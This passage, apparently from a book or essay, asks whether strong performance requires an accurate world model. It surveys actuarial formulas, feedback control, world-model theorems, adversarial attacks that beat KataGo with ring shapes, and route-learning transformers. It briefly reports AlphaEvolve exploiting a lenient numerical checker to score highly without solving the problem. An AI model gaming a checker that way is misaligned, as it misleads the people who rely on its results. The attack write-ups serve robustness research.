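| First-year grades (90 students, 10 measures) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings (111 students, 3 measures) | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The judges in the last row were the committee that had admitted the students, although Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students for that comparison. Random weights work because changing the weights often changes the ranking very little. For example, if two measures X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing which variables to consider but bad at combining them.

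The equal-weights formula for faculty ratings doesn't model how students learn or why some give up. It isn't a good predictor either, since its correlation of 0.48 with the ratings accounts for only 23 per cent of their variation. It beat the committee because the committee's judgements were even less accurate, accounting for about 4 per cent.

It may seem odd that equal weights, which are almost certainly wrong, can beat weights fitted to real cases. Statisticians explain this by splitting the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

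expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the difference between the truth and the method's average prediction over repeated fits to fresh samples. Variance measures how much its predictions change from one sample to the next. Noise is the variation that no method could predict from the same information.

Suppose a hospital has ten corridors. Trips take 80 seconds on average through five of them and 90 through the other five, but individual trips vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 20 seconds (a variance of 400). A detailed model estimates each corridor's average from n trips through it, so it has no bias and a variance of 400/n. A crude model uses the average of all 10n trips for every corridor, as if they were all equally fast. It is off by about 5 seconds for every corridor, so its squared bias is 25, but its variance is only 40/n.

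Leaving out noise, which is the same for both models, the expected squared error with four trips per corridor is 100 for the detailed model and 25 + 10 = 35 for the crude one. With 16 trips per corridor, the errors fall to 25 and 27.5. The crude model is wrong about the hospital however much data it gets, but it predicts better until there are about 15 trips per corridor.

Dawes's rule of thumb is that regression needs 15 to 20 cases per measure to do better than equal weights. Equal weights did better in the study of grades, which had nine students per measure, while regression did clearly better in the study of neurosis and psychosis, which had 78 patients per measure. Grove and Meehl found that weighted formulas also did best in the larger set of studies. A simple wrong model is therefore a good choice when data are scarce, but a worse one as more data become available.

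### What the experts knew and the formulas did not

One objection is that these contests prevented the experts from using what they know best. Meehl gave the example of a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday. A person who knows about the leg will predict that he stays at home, but a formula with no variable for broken legs will still give a 90 per cent chance that he goes.

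The studies did not generally keep such facts from the experts. In most of the 136, the experts had all the information used in the formula and more, and in none did they have less. Grove and Meehl also left out studies in which experts could decline to predict the hardest cases. Facts as decisive as a broken leg may be rare, while many cases look exceptional to experts but are not. In one study in Meehl's book, counsellors who knew the formula's prediction and adjusted it tended to make it less accurate, though the result was of borderline statistical significance. Meehl proposed recording how often experts are right when they say a case is different, and listening to them if their record is good.

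Experts may also notice things that are hard to turn into numbers, such as a patient's manner, but a formula can use these impressions once the expert has written them down. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their codes did.

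Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that the comparison favours statistical rules almost by definition, because it scores predictions by their average. Suppose that a share q of all people with the same data will break their parole, and that a forecaster gives each of them a probability p. If the score is the squared error, the average for the group is:

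q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

For any forecaster who has only the shared data, the best p is therefore q, the rate in the group, and giving some members a higher number and others a lower one only adds to the error. This does not explain why experts with additional facts so rarely won, so the studies are still needed.

Recht also points out that the contest requires a short list of possible outcomes, machine-readable data and a future that resembles the past. A formula's consistency removes random errors but not systematic ones, so when the population changes, the formula makes the same mistake in every case until someone updates it.

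Even in medicine, formulas do not always outperform experts. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that rules for diagnosing disease were rarely better than doctors' judgement in the few studies available. Usually, one missed fewer cases of disease and the other raised fewer false alarms. Nearly half of Grove and colleagues' studies also found formulas and experts roughly equal. The safest conclusion from the whole literature is that crude formulas often match experts and sometimes beat them, at a fraction of the cost.

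### Acting, measuring and acting again

An error in a system's model may hardly matter if the system can look at the result of its action and try again. Systems that act in the world can often do this, but a formula that predicts a student's grades gets only one attempt.

Suppose a robot is 100 centimetres from its charging dock. Its model predicts that the wheels will carry it as far as it commands, but they slip, and it covers only 80 per cent of the distance. After one move, it is 20 centimetres short. If it measures the remaining gap before each new move and commands that distance, it is 4 centimetres short after the second move and 0.8 centimetres short after the third, even though its model has not improved.

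More generally, let k be the true effect of an action divided by the effect the model predicts. Each move removes a share k of the gap, so after n moves the gap is:

gap_n = (1 − k)^n × gap_0

The gap shrinks towards zero whenever 1 − k is between −1 and 1, so k must be between 0 and 2. With k = 1.5, the robot overshoots by 50 centimetres, comes back 25 centimetres too far, and then overshoots by 12.5. At k = 2, it jumps from one side of the dock to the other forever, and above 2 each jump is longer than the last. If k is negative, the robot moves away from the dock every time. The model therefore has to be right about the direction of the effect, but it can be far off about the size. The robot also has to measure the gap correctly, because if its sensor reads 5 centimetres too much, it will stop 5 centimetres beyond the dock.

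Delay makes this much harder. Suppose each reading is one move old, and the wheels again cover 80 per cent of the commanded distance. After the first move the robot is 20 centimetres from the dock, but its reading is still 100, so it drives another 80 centimetres and ends up 60 beyond the dock. Its next reading is 20, so it drives forward again and ends up 76 centimetres beyond. It needs about 40 moves to settle within a centimetre of the dock. With this delay, the robot settles only if k is between 0 and 1. At k = 1, where the model of the wheels is perfect, it keeps swinging between a metre short of the dock and a metre beyond it.

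The robot can avoid the problem by waiting for a fresh reading before each move. If it has no time to wait, it can subtract the expected effect of moves it has already made but cannot yet see, which requires a model.

Feedback also fails if a mistake cannot be undone. If a staircase begins 20 centimetres beyond the dock, the robot falls down it on the first move whenever k is above 1.2, even though on level ground it would have reached the dock with any value below 2. If it commands only half of the gap at a time, it avoids the stairs for any k below 2.4 but takes longer to arrive. This does not help when the action cannot be divided into smaller steps, such as launching a rocket.

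### Brooks's argument against internal models

Rodney Brooks, the critic of hand-built world models, made a general case for this kind of correction in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). Robots of the time typically used their sensors to build a map, made a plan on the map and then carried it out. This was slow, and if someone moved a chair in the meantime, the plan could be wrong. Brooks proposed that the robot consult the world itself, which is always up to date and complete in every detail. This works if the robot senses the right things often enough.

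Rodney Brooks built robots from layers, each connecting sensors directly to motors. The lowest layer kept the robot away from obstacles, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. No layer needed a central map. Herbert, a robot from his laboratory, collected empty drink cans from offices. No part of the program sent Herbert's arm a signal that a can was there. Instead, the wheels stopped when the robot was in front of a can, and the arm started to move once the wheels had stopped.

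The argument works well for what a robot can sense now and respond to in time. But a robot cannot sense what will happen later, or what would happen if it acted differently. In the hospital with two corridors, even a perfect camera always shows the east corridor clear from the pharmacy door, because the beds appear only after the robot has set off. To get a blood sample to the ward within two minutes, the robot needs either a model that includes the risk of meeting a bed or a fixed rule to take such samples through the west corridor.

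A rule like that also contains knowledge about the world, which comes from an engineer or from many earlier trips. Brooks and his colleagues likewise used what they knew about offices and drink cans to design Herbert's layers. Fixed rules become harder to supply as the number of goals grows, and an agent that is competent at enough goals provably contains a model.

### Many attempts and one checker

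On some tasks, a system can make mistakes and discard them before it acts. Suppose a program solves a problem in only 1 per cent of attempts, but a checker recognises every correct answer and rejects every wrong one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 500 attempts all fail is 0.99^500, or 0.7 per cent. Together, the program and the checker succeed 99.3 per cent of the time, and would outscore a person who solves nine problems in ten.

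Repeated attempts can make up for a model's errors only if the attempts fail for different reasons. Suppose the program solves half of the problems in 2 per cent of attempts and never solves the other half, because its model is wrong about something they depend on. Its average success rate is still 1 per cent per attempt, but 500 attempts solve only half of the problems, and another 500 would add almost nothing.

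The checker also has to be far more accurate than the program. Among 10,000 answers from the program with the 1 per cent success rate, 100 are right and 9,900 are wrong. A checker that passes all the right answers and 1 per cent of the wrong ones classifies more than 99 per cent of the answers correctly. But it passes 99 wrong answers along with the 100 right ones, so only about half of what it passes is right. If the program succeeds in one attempt in 1,000, that share falls to about 9 per cent. More attempts do not raise the share, because they produce right and wrong answers in the same proportions. For 99 per cent of the passed answers to be right at the original success rate, the checker could pass only about one wrong answer in 10,000.

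Mathematics and programming suit this method because computers can check many answers exactly. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues described in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), uses language models to suggest changes to a computer program. It runs each changed program, scores the results automatically and gives some of the best programs back to the language models as starting points, so later attempts build on earlier ones.

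One of the problems was to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with as few multiplications of single numbers as possible. The standard method takes 64. Volker Strassen published a faster method in 1969, which takes 49 when applied twice. AlphaEvolve developed a search program that found a method with 48. Readers can accept this result without trusting the language models, because a correct method must exactly reproduce a known table of 4,096 numbers, which a computer can check quickly. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent and improved on it in about 20 per cent.

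The mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues later tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025). Tao has described how an overly lenient checker failed on a problem that called for a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The first checker accepted distances that were equal to within a tiny numerical tolerance, and AlphaEvolve placed many of the corners in almost the same spot, so that the differences between distances fell within that tolerance. A search that keeps the highest-scoring answers tends to find such flaws, so even a flaw that random answers would rarely exploit can do a lot of damage. Tao recommends exact arithmetic where possible and cautious scoring where it isn't, and says that designing a checker without such flaws takes considerable human effort.

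## When does good performance require an accurate model?

The hospital's east corridor takes 60 + 120p seconds on average, where p is the chance of meeting a bed. If a competent robot prefers it to the 100-second west corridor, an observer can infer only that p is at most 1/3. Suppose the hospital opens two more routes, one that reliably takes 80 seconds and one that reliably takes 90. If the robot prefers the 80-second route to the east corridor, and the east corridor to the 90-second route, p must be between 1/6 and 1/4. With enough choices of this kind, the observer could work out p almost exactly, so a robot that makes them all correctly must somehow contain that number. Several theorems use this idea to show that some kinds of competence require an accurate model.

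### The good regulator theorem

The best-known claim of this kind is much older and weaker. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) considers a regulator that responds to the state of a system, where the state and the response together produce an output. A good regulator minimizes the output's entropy, which means it makes the output as predictable as possible.

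Suppose a heater has to keep a room at 20 degrees, which takes the high setting on cold days and the low setting on mild days. The best regulator's settings therefore match the weather one for one, and this match makes the regulator a "model" in the theorem's sense.

The proof shows only that the best and simplest regulator always responds to the same state with the same action. Choosing at random between heater settings would make the room's temperature less predictable if the settings lead to different temperatures, and would add complexity for no benefit if they lead to the same one. But in a room so well insulated that the low setting gives 20 degrees in any weather, the best and simplest regulator always leaves the heater on low. This regulator satisfies the theorem without containing any information about the weather.

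*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) makes this objection and credits it to John Wentworth, who calls the 1970 paper's title and summary misleading in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. Wentworth also proposes a repair, in which a regulator may have to build an internal model if it must pass its observations through an information bottleneck. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) adds that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model, which suggests that the original theorem does not extend easily beyond its narrow setting.

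### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to proving that good performance requires an accurate model. Its theorem limits the model's error given the agent's performance, whereas the simulation lemma limits the loss in performance given the model's accuracy.

They assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can see the state, and the next state depends only on the current state and action, with probabilities that never change. The agent must also be able to reach any state from any other, which rules out irreversible accidents such as falling down a staircase.

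A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. An agent may have to achieve several simple goals in order, and the number of these sub-goals is the depth, n, of the overall goal. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might succeed either by carrying out a series of repairs or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

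The agent's policy takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action, and the same inputs always produce the same action. A failure rate of δ means that, for every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest chance any agent could achieve. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

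Richens and colleagues prove that one can then estimate every transition probability in the environment from the agent's policy alone. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the estimate P̂ satisfies:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with probability P = 0.5 and an agent that succeeds 90% as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.1), the error is at most about 0.24 at a goal depth of n = 11, 0.075 at n = 101 and 0.024 at n = 1,001. An agent that can handle only short goals may therefore be badly wrong about the environment. But even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.9) must be right to within 0.07 if it maintains that rate at a depth of 1,001. For transitions that always or never happen, the bound is zero.

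The theorem applies regardless of how engineers build or train the agent. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent trained without an explicit model, as Brooks's argument might recommend, must still learn a model to pursue a wide range of distant goals.

### How choices reveal a probability

In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. Suppose the hospital robot must press a green or a red button and then make 50 trips down the east corridor. If it pressed green, it succeeds by meeting a bed on at most k trips. If it pressed red, it succeeds by meeting a bed on more than k. The true chance of meeting a bed is 0.2 on each trip, so the robot will meet a bed on about ten trips.

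| k | Chance of success after green (%) | Chance of success after red (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31 | 69 |
| 9 | 44 | 56 |
| 10 | 58 | 42 |
| 11 | 71 | 29 |

A robot that always picks the more likely side presses red for every k up to 9 and green from 10 onwards. An observer who knows nothing about the corridor can go through the values of k, see the switch at 10, and divide 10 by 50 to get 0.2.

An imperfect robot may sometimes pick the less likely side, but if δ is 0.1, it can do so only when that side is at least nine tenths as likely as the other. None of the bets is that close, so the robot still switches to green at exactly 10. If δ is 0.5, it can switch at 9, 10 or 11, and the observer's estimate will be between 0.18 and 0.22. If δ is 0.9, it can switch at any point from 6 to 14, and the estimate will be between 0.12 and 0.28.

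These bets have a depth of 101 because pressing a button is one sub-goal and each trip adds two more, entering the corridor and getting the required outcome. With more trips, the share of trips that involve a bed varies less, so the switch gives a more precise estimate of the probability. The agent can always come back for another trip because it is assumed to be able to get from any state to any other. The observer can reconstruct the whole transition function by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome.

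### What the experiment recovered

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this method in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state. They trained agents on random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length, and then offered them bets with depths of up to 600.

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the failure rate δ was 1. The theorem guaranteed nothing in this case, because its bound divides by 1 − δ. The estimates were still fairly accurate. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the mean error was 0.066 at a depth of 10, 0.032 at 100 and 0.031 at 600. For agents trained on 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155 between depths of 10 and 600. A low average failure rate seems to be enough for fairly accurate estimates in practice, at least in a small environment.

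The agents planned with a model that they had estimated from the random walks, although the extraction method had no access to it. The experiment therefore confirms that the method can recover an existing model, but it does not test whether agents trained without a model develop one. Most of the remaining error probably came from inaccuracies in the agents' own models. A walk of 10,000 steps gives about 100 observations for each combination of state and action, so an estimate of a probability of 0.2 is typically off by about 0.03.

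### What an agent can do without

An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes does not need an accurate model. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that chooses optimally whenever it must reach a goal at the next step. Its choices show which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely it is to succeed. A robot that always picks the corridor more likely to be clear may be choosing between probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, or between 0.3 and 0.1. The agent's choices would be equally good in an environment where every action had the same effects, so they don't rule out any value for any single transition probability. The buttons avoid this problem because both sides of the bet depend on the same probability.

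Agents can also remain ignorant of rare events. If P is 0.01 and δ is 0.1, the error bound at a depth of 101 is 0.015, which is larger than P, so the agent may act as if the event never happens. At a depth of 1,001, the bound falls to 0.005, still half of P.

The theorem also does not show that an agent uses a model to make its choices. Suppose an engineer gives the robot a table that lists the right button for every k. The observer can recover the 0.2 from this robot just as easily as from one that calculates the odds, because the proof uses only the choices. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They prove that the policy contains the information needed to simulate the environment, but they do not claim that the agent plans with it or knows it in any deeper sense. This distinction hardly affects whether a system can do without accurate information, but it matters a great deal for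 predicting how the system will behave on untested goals.

### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem covers agents that see the whole state and never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions, with some trade-offs.

A robot that tosses a fair coin to choose its button wins half of its bets on average, whatever k is, so it does at least half as well as the best possible agent without knowing anything about beds. Cifuentes rules out this strategy by requiring a failure rate below one half. The observer then looks for the value of k at which the agent starts to press green more often than red. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 500 trips, the error is at most 0.032, compared with 0.024 for an agent that never chooses at random.

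The extension to hidden states is more surprising, because it applies even to an agent that receives the same observation everywhere and never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that the agent does not need to navigate. If it moves at random for long enough, it will enter the east corridor 50 times and meet as many beds on average as an agent that went there on purpose. It only needs to know which side of the bet to take. Meeting the goals in the proof therefore requires accurate knowledge of one probability and almost no skill at navigating.

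Cifuentes points out two ways this result could fail. If a goal specifies what the agent must observe rather than which state it must reach, an agent to which everything looks the same can be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. And if each step carries a penalty, random movement is no longer optimal, so the proof may not work. Most real tasks reward speed, so the second caveat limits how far the result applies to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

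He also shows that much simpler bets are enough. Suppose the hospital robot can bet either that it will meet a bed on its next trip, which has a 20 per cent chance, or that its next s trips will all be clear. The chance of seven clear trips is 21 per cent, and the chance of eight is 17 per cent. A robot that always bets on the more likely outcome will therefore bet on seven clear trips but not on eight. An observer who sees only these two choices can conclude that the chance of meeting a bed is between 18.8 and 20.4 per cent.

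### Systems built for one task

Many systems that outperform people have only one goal. When MuZero plays Go, for example, it always tries to win, and nobody can give it the goal of predicting how often some transition will occur. The theorem does not apply to such a system. The system may contain an accurate model, but success at its one goal doesn't prove that it does.

An agent needs to handle a narrower range of goals than the phrase "general agents" suggests. Richens and colleagues state their theorem for all goals up to depth n, but for each transition the proof uses only about as many bets as the depth allows. To find the chance of meeting a bed, the observer needs only bets about beds. By the same reasoning, a program that insures the hospital against late deliveries must contain a good estimate of this chance if it sets the right price for every kind of policy, even if it cannot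 steer a robot. In the experiment's environment, which had up to 500 possible transitions, an observer could recover them all only if the agent did well on a separate family of bets for each one.

A system built for one task may therefore need accurate information about a few probabilities and none about the rest. The accuracy it needs depends on how finely its decisions distinguish between possible values. A full set of insurance prices requires knowing p almost exactly, but the choice between the two corridors does not.

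The theorem also measures performance against the best possible agent, not against people. Suppose the best agent could achieve a set of difficult goals 90 per cent of the time, while people manage 20 per cent and an AI system 30 per cent. The system outperforms people, but its failure rate δ is two thirds because it succeeds only a third as often as the best agent. If it does this well on every goal up to a depth of 101, its error for P = 0.5 can be as large as 0.12. Where people are already close to the best possible performance, a system that consistently beats them must have a low δ, so the theorem requires its model to be more accurate.

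### Agents that are competent only in places

The assumption that one failure rate covers every goal is demanding, because a single goal at which the agent always fails makes the bound useless. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticise the theorem on this point in *World Models in Pieces*. They consider suboptimal agents whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal. They prove that, for any failure rate between 0 and 1, such an agent will exceed that rate at some goal if there is no limit on how deep goals can be. As a rough illustration, an agent that is 1 per cent less likely than the best one to complete each sub-goal has less than half the best possible chance of completing 69 in a row.

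This suggests that real agents will often satisfy the 2025 theorem's assumption only for fairly short goals, where the bound is loose. It does not refute the theorem, which limits the depth to n and lets agents use their whole history.

Lu and colleagues therefore assess an agent one transition at a time. They offer it bets that depend only on that transition and check whether its choices are consistent with the true probability. If they are, Lu and colleagues certify the transition. The agent's choices then give an estimate of P with an error of at most:

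1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

Here δ is the failure rate on those bets alone, and it must be below one half. For P = 0.5, n = 100 and δ = 0.01, the error is at most 0.008. With δ = 0.1, it is at most 0.037, and this bound never falls below 0.031 however large n becomes. The 2025 bound keeps shrinking as n grows, so for large enough n it is tighter, provided the agent meets its stronger assumption.

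To certify a transition, the examiner must already know its true probability or have a good estimate from a simulator or records. The examiner can therefore use the method to check where an agent's behaviour agrees with known facts, but cannot safely use it to learn new ones.

An agent's behaviour reveals much less about its model of the world when it performs badly. Lu and colleagues prove that one can then construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would be good. The three hospital porters who always go west would be right if beds blocked the east corridor on more than one trip in three. Their route doesn't show whether they believe this or know the true figure and choose badly.

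Lu and colleagues tested an agent in a maze with 625 positions. They placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but it often got stuck in loops when it went for the pen and paper. It planned its routes with an explicit model learned from experience, so its failures where that model was poor are unsurprising. But it opened the door reliably even though the model was wrong about other parts of the maze.

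### Adapting when the environment changes

The 2025 theorem assumes that transition probabilities never change. Richens and Everitt had already concluded that an agent needs causal knowledge to keep performing well when the environment does change. Causal knowledge covers what would happen if someone intervened, as well as which things tend to occur together.

Suppose 20 per cent of the patients on a ward have an infection, and that 90 per cent of infected patients have a fever, compared with 10 per cent of the others. Only 2.7 per cent of the patients without a fever are infected, so a program that has learned this from the ward's records sends them home. Another ward then admits similar patients but gives all of them a drug that removes fever. If the infection causes the fever, the drug doesn't affect the infection, and 20 per cent of these patients are infected despite having no fever.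 If the fever caused the infection and the drug prevented it in time, only 2.7 per cent would be infected. The first ward's records fit both explanations equally well, so without further information no program can determine whether to send the second ward's patients home.

Richens and Everitt study an agent that makes a single decision based on what it can observe. They consider changes that set a variable to a fixed value, shift its value, or do either with some probability. The agent knows what has changed but cannot retrain. They prove that if the agent makes the best decision after every such change, one can reconstruct the causal model from its decisions. This model covers every variable that affects the outcome the agent cares about, including those it never observes, and specifies which variables influence which others and with what probabilities. The proof works for all environments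 except the rare ones where the numbers happen to cancel exactly.

As with the buttons, the proof depends on finding the point where the decision changes. Suppose a doctor who has no information about individual patients treats them all if the chance of infection is above 10 per cent. She then learns that a colleague has already cured a random share of the patients. If she would stop treating them once that share reached one half, she must have estimated the original chance of infection at 20 per cent.

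For an imperfect agent with small regret, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to the regret, although the weakest causal links may be impossible to detect. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can keep its regret low after any of these changes. An accurate causal model is therefore necessary and sufficient for this kind of adaptation.

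Richens and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that adapting to a new environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. Suppose two features of the environment always change at the same moment because one causes the other. An agent can predict both correctly, and so achieve any goal in that environment, without knowing which is the cause. It needs to know which is the cause only if someone intervenes to change one of them.

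The proof covers only decisions that do not influence the environment, such as a diagnosis. In 2025, Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to sequences of decisions, according to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026). The theorem also requires the agent to handle changes to every variable in its environment, which is more than most jobs require of people. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that can handle only some of these changes must still have learned part of the causal model, but they do not prove how much.

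## Does strong performance show that the model inside is accurate?

The theorems about general agents apply only to an agent that succeeds across a wide range of goals. Most high scores come from a narrower range, such as games against ordinary opponents or trips between ordinary places. In Go and in street navigation, researchers have tested strong systems outside that range, and some failed badly.

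### Beating the strongest Go programs with bad Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. Like AlphaZero, it combines a neural network with a search that uses the game's exact rules.

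In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against frozen copies of KataGo, first weak early versions and then stronger ones. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies during its own search, but it had no access to the network's parameters.

The first attacker exploited a detail of computer Go scoring by leading KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version, so they trained a new attacker.

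The new attacker wins by leading KataGo to build a large circle of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then capturing the whole circle. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet the attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against it. Even with 10 million simulations per move, which take over an hour on a high-end home computer, KataGo lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

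The attacker loses to human amateurs, but people can copy its method. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People have since used rings to beat several more.

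### How the defences fared

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon lost its advantage and won none of 50 games against a later version that used only 32 simulations per move. But after further training, the attacker won 47 per cent of games against that version when it used 4,096 simulations per move.

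Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested newer versions of KataGo and two other defences. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the other, they changed the type of network. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe that fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new attackers against each defence.

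| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97 |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10,000,000 | 72 |
| KataGo with ring positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47 |
| The same, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65 |
| The same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42 |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78 |

The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo won most games against every attacker it had trained against, and one new attacker that won 81 per cent of games at 512 simulations won only 4 per cent at 4,096. But almost every reliable attack was another version of the ring, with a different size, position or arrangement of stones inside. People find these versions about equally easy to defend against. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Tseng et al.,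 2024) used 24 games containing rings to test a network that combines convolution with a transformer, and reports that it was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable.

Since the type of network does not seem to be the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that only faces opponents that play like it does may rarely explore positions that both sides misjudge.

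### What KataGo got wrong

KataGo's search applies the rules of Go, so it models the effect of each move exactly. It still seriously misjudges who is likely to win from certain positions. A longer search can correct this error if it reaches the capture, but even 10 million simulations per move were often not enough.

Another of Tseng and colleagues' attackers won 91 per cent of games at 512 simulations. It won by getting KataGo to give away two stones in a place where the rule against repeating a position then stopped KataGo from recapturing. KataGo fell for this even though it had trained with the rule and its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids.

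KataGo still outperforms people who play Go in the usual way, but it loses to people who have learned to make rings. The program had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weaknesses behind these attacks before them. KataGo's earlier record was a fair measure of its play against ordinary opponents, but it contained almost no information about how the program would do against people who make rings.

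It is less clear whether KataGo's network detects rings at all. Tseng and colleagues write that the best Go programs fail to represent cyclic shapes, which amateurs easily learn. But Wang and colleagues had compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25 and then differed strongly in a few parts of layer 26. Something in the network therefore responds to the difference, which the losses alone could not have revealed, even though the network's estimate of the winner is wrong.

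### Directions through Manhattan

In their Manhattan taxi study, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a neural network that gives excellent directions has learned the street map. They took the starting points and destinations of real taxi rides from early 2014 and traced routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southeast". They trained the networks on millions of these routes but never gave them the map.

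Vafa and colleagues made three training sets. The first contained 2.9 million shortest routes. For the second, they added random delays to the streets to imitate traffic and collected 31 million routes that were shortest with those delays. The third contained 91 million random walks through the streets, with each walk's stopping point used as its destination. On each set, they trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict the next direction. The model for the first set had 89 million parameters, and the other two had 1.5 billion each.

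The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new origin-destination pairs. Nearly all the turns it predicted were legal, and a probe correctly identified the taxi's current intersection from the model's internal activity 91 per cent of the time. By these measures, the model seemed to have learned the map.

### The compression and distinction tests

In the disc-dropping game, a program that picks columns at random nearly always makes a legal move, so legal next moves are also weak evidence of a good map. Suppose column one has room for two more discs on board A and three on board B, and the boards are otherwise the same. The same next moves are legal on both. The legal moves differ only after two more discs have gone into column one, when a third is legal on B but not on A.

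Vafa and colleagues call the set of such continuations the boundary between two states. Each continuation in it is legal from both states until its last step, which is legal from only one. The distinction test compares the true boundary with the boundary that the model draws:

recall = true differences that the model also draws / all true differences

precision = differences drawn by the model that are real / all differences drawn by the model

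The random program draws no differences, so its recall is zero.

The compression test uses two sequences that lead to the same state, such as discs dropped in columns one and three in either order, so a model that treats them differently is making an error. The random program passes this test perfectly because it treats all boards alike. A model therefore has to do well on both tests to show that it keeps track of the state.

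In Manhattan, a state consists of the taxi's current intersection and its destination. For the compression test, Vafa and colleagues chose pairs of equally long routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. They generated 30 continuations after the first route in each pair and checked whether the model also allowed them after the second, meaning that it gave every step a probability above 1 per cent. The score is the share of pairs that pass.

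| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with delays | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The model that found 97 per cent of shortest routes passed only 10 per cent of compression tests. The model trained on random walks told different states apart almost perfectly but failed half of the compression tests.

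These scores are sensitive to small errors and to the choice of threshold. A single bad step in any of the 30 continuations fails the whole pair, so if each continuation had an independent 2.3 per cent chance of failing, about half of the pairs would fail. Lowering the threshold from 1 per cent to one in a million raises the random-walk model's compression score to 0.99 but reduces its distinction recall to 0.11. Vafa and colleagues tried several thresholds, and every model failed at least one test at each of them.

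The models trained on shortest routes may also give a legal turn a low probability because it makes the route longer, even if they have learned that the street exists. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) point out the same problem in chess, where a model trained only on good games cannot tell illegal moves from bad ones.

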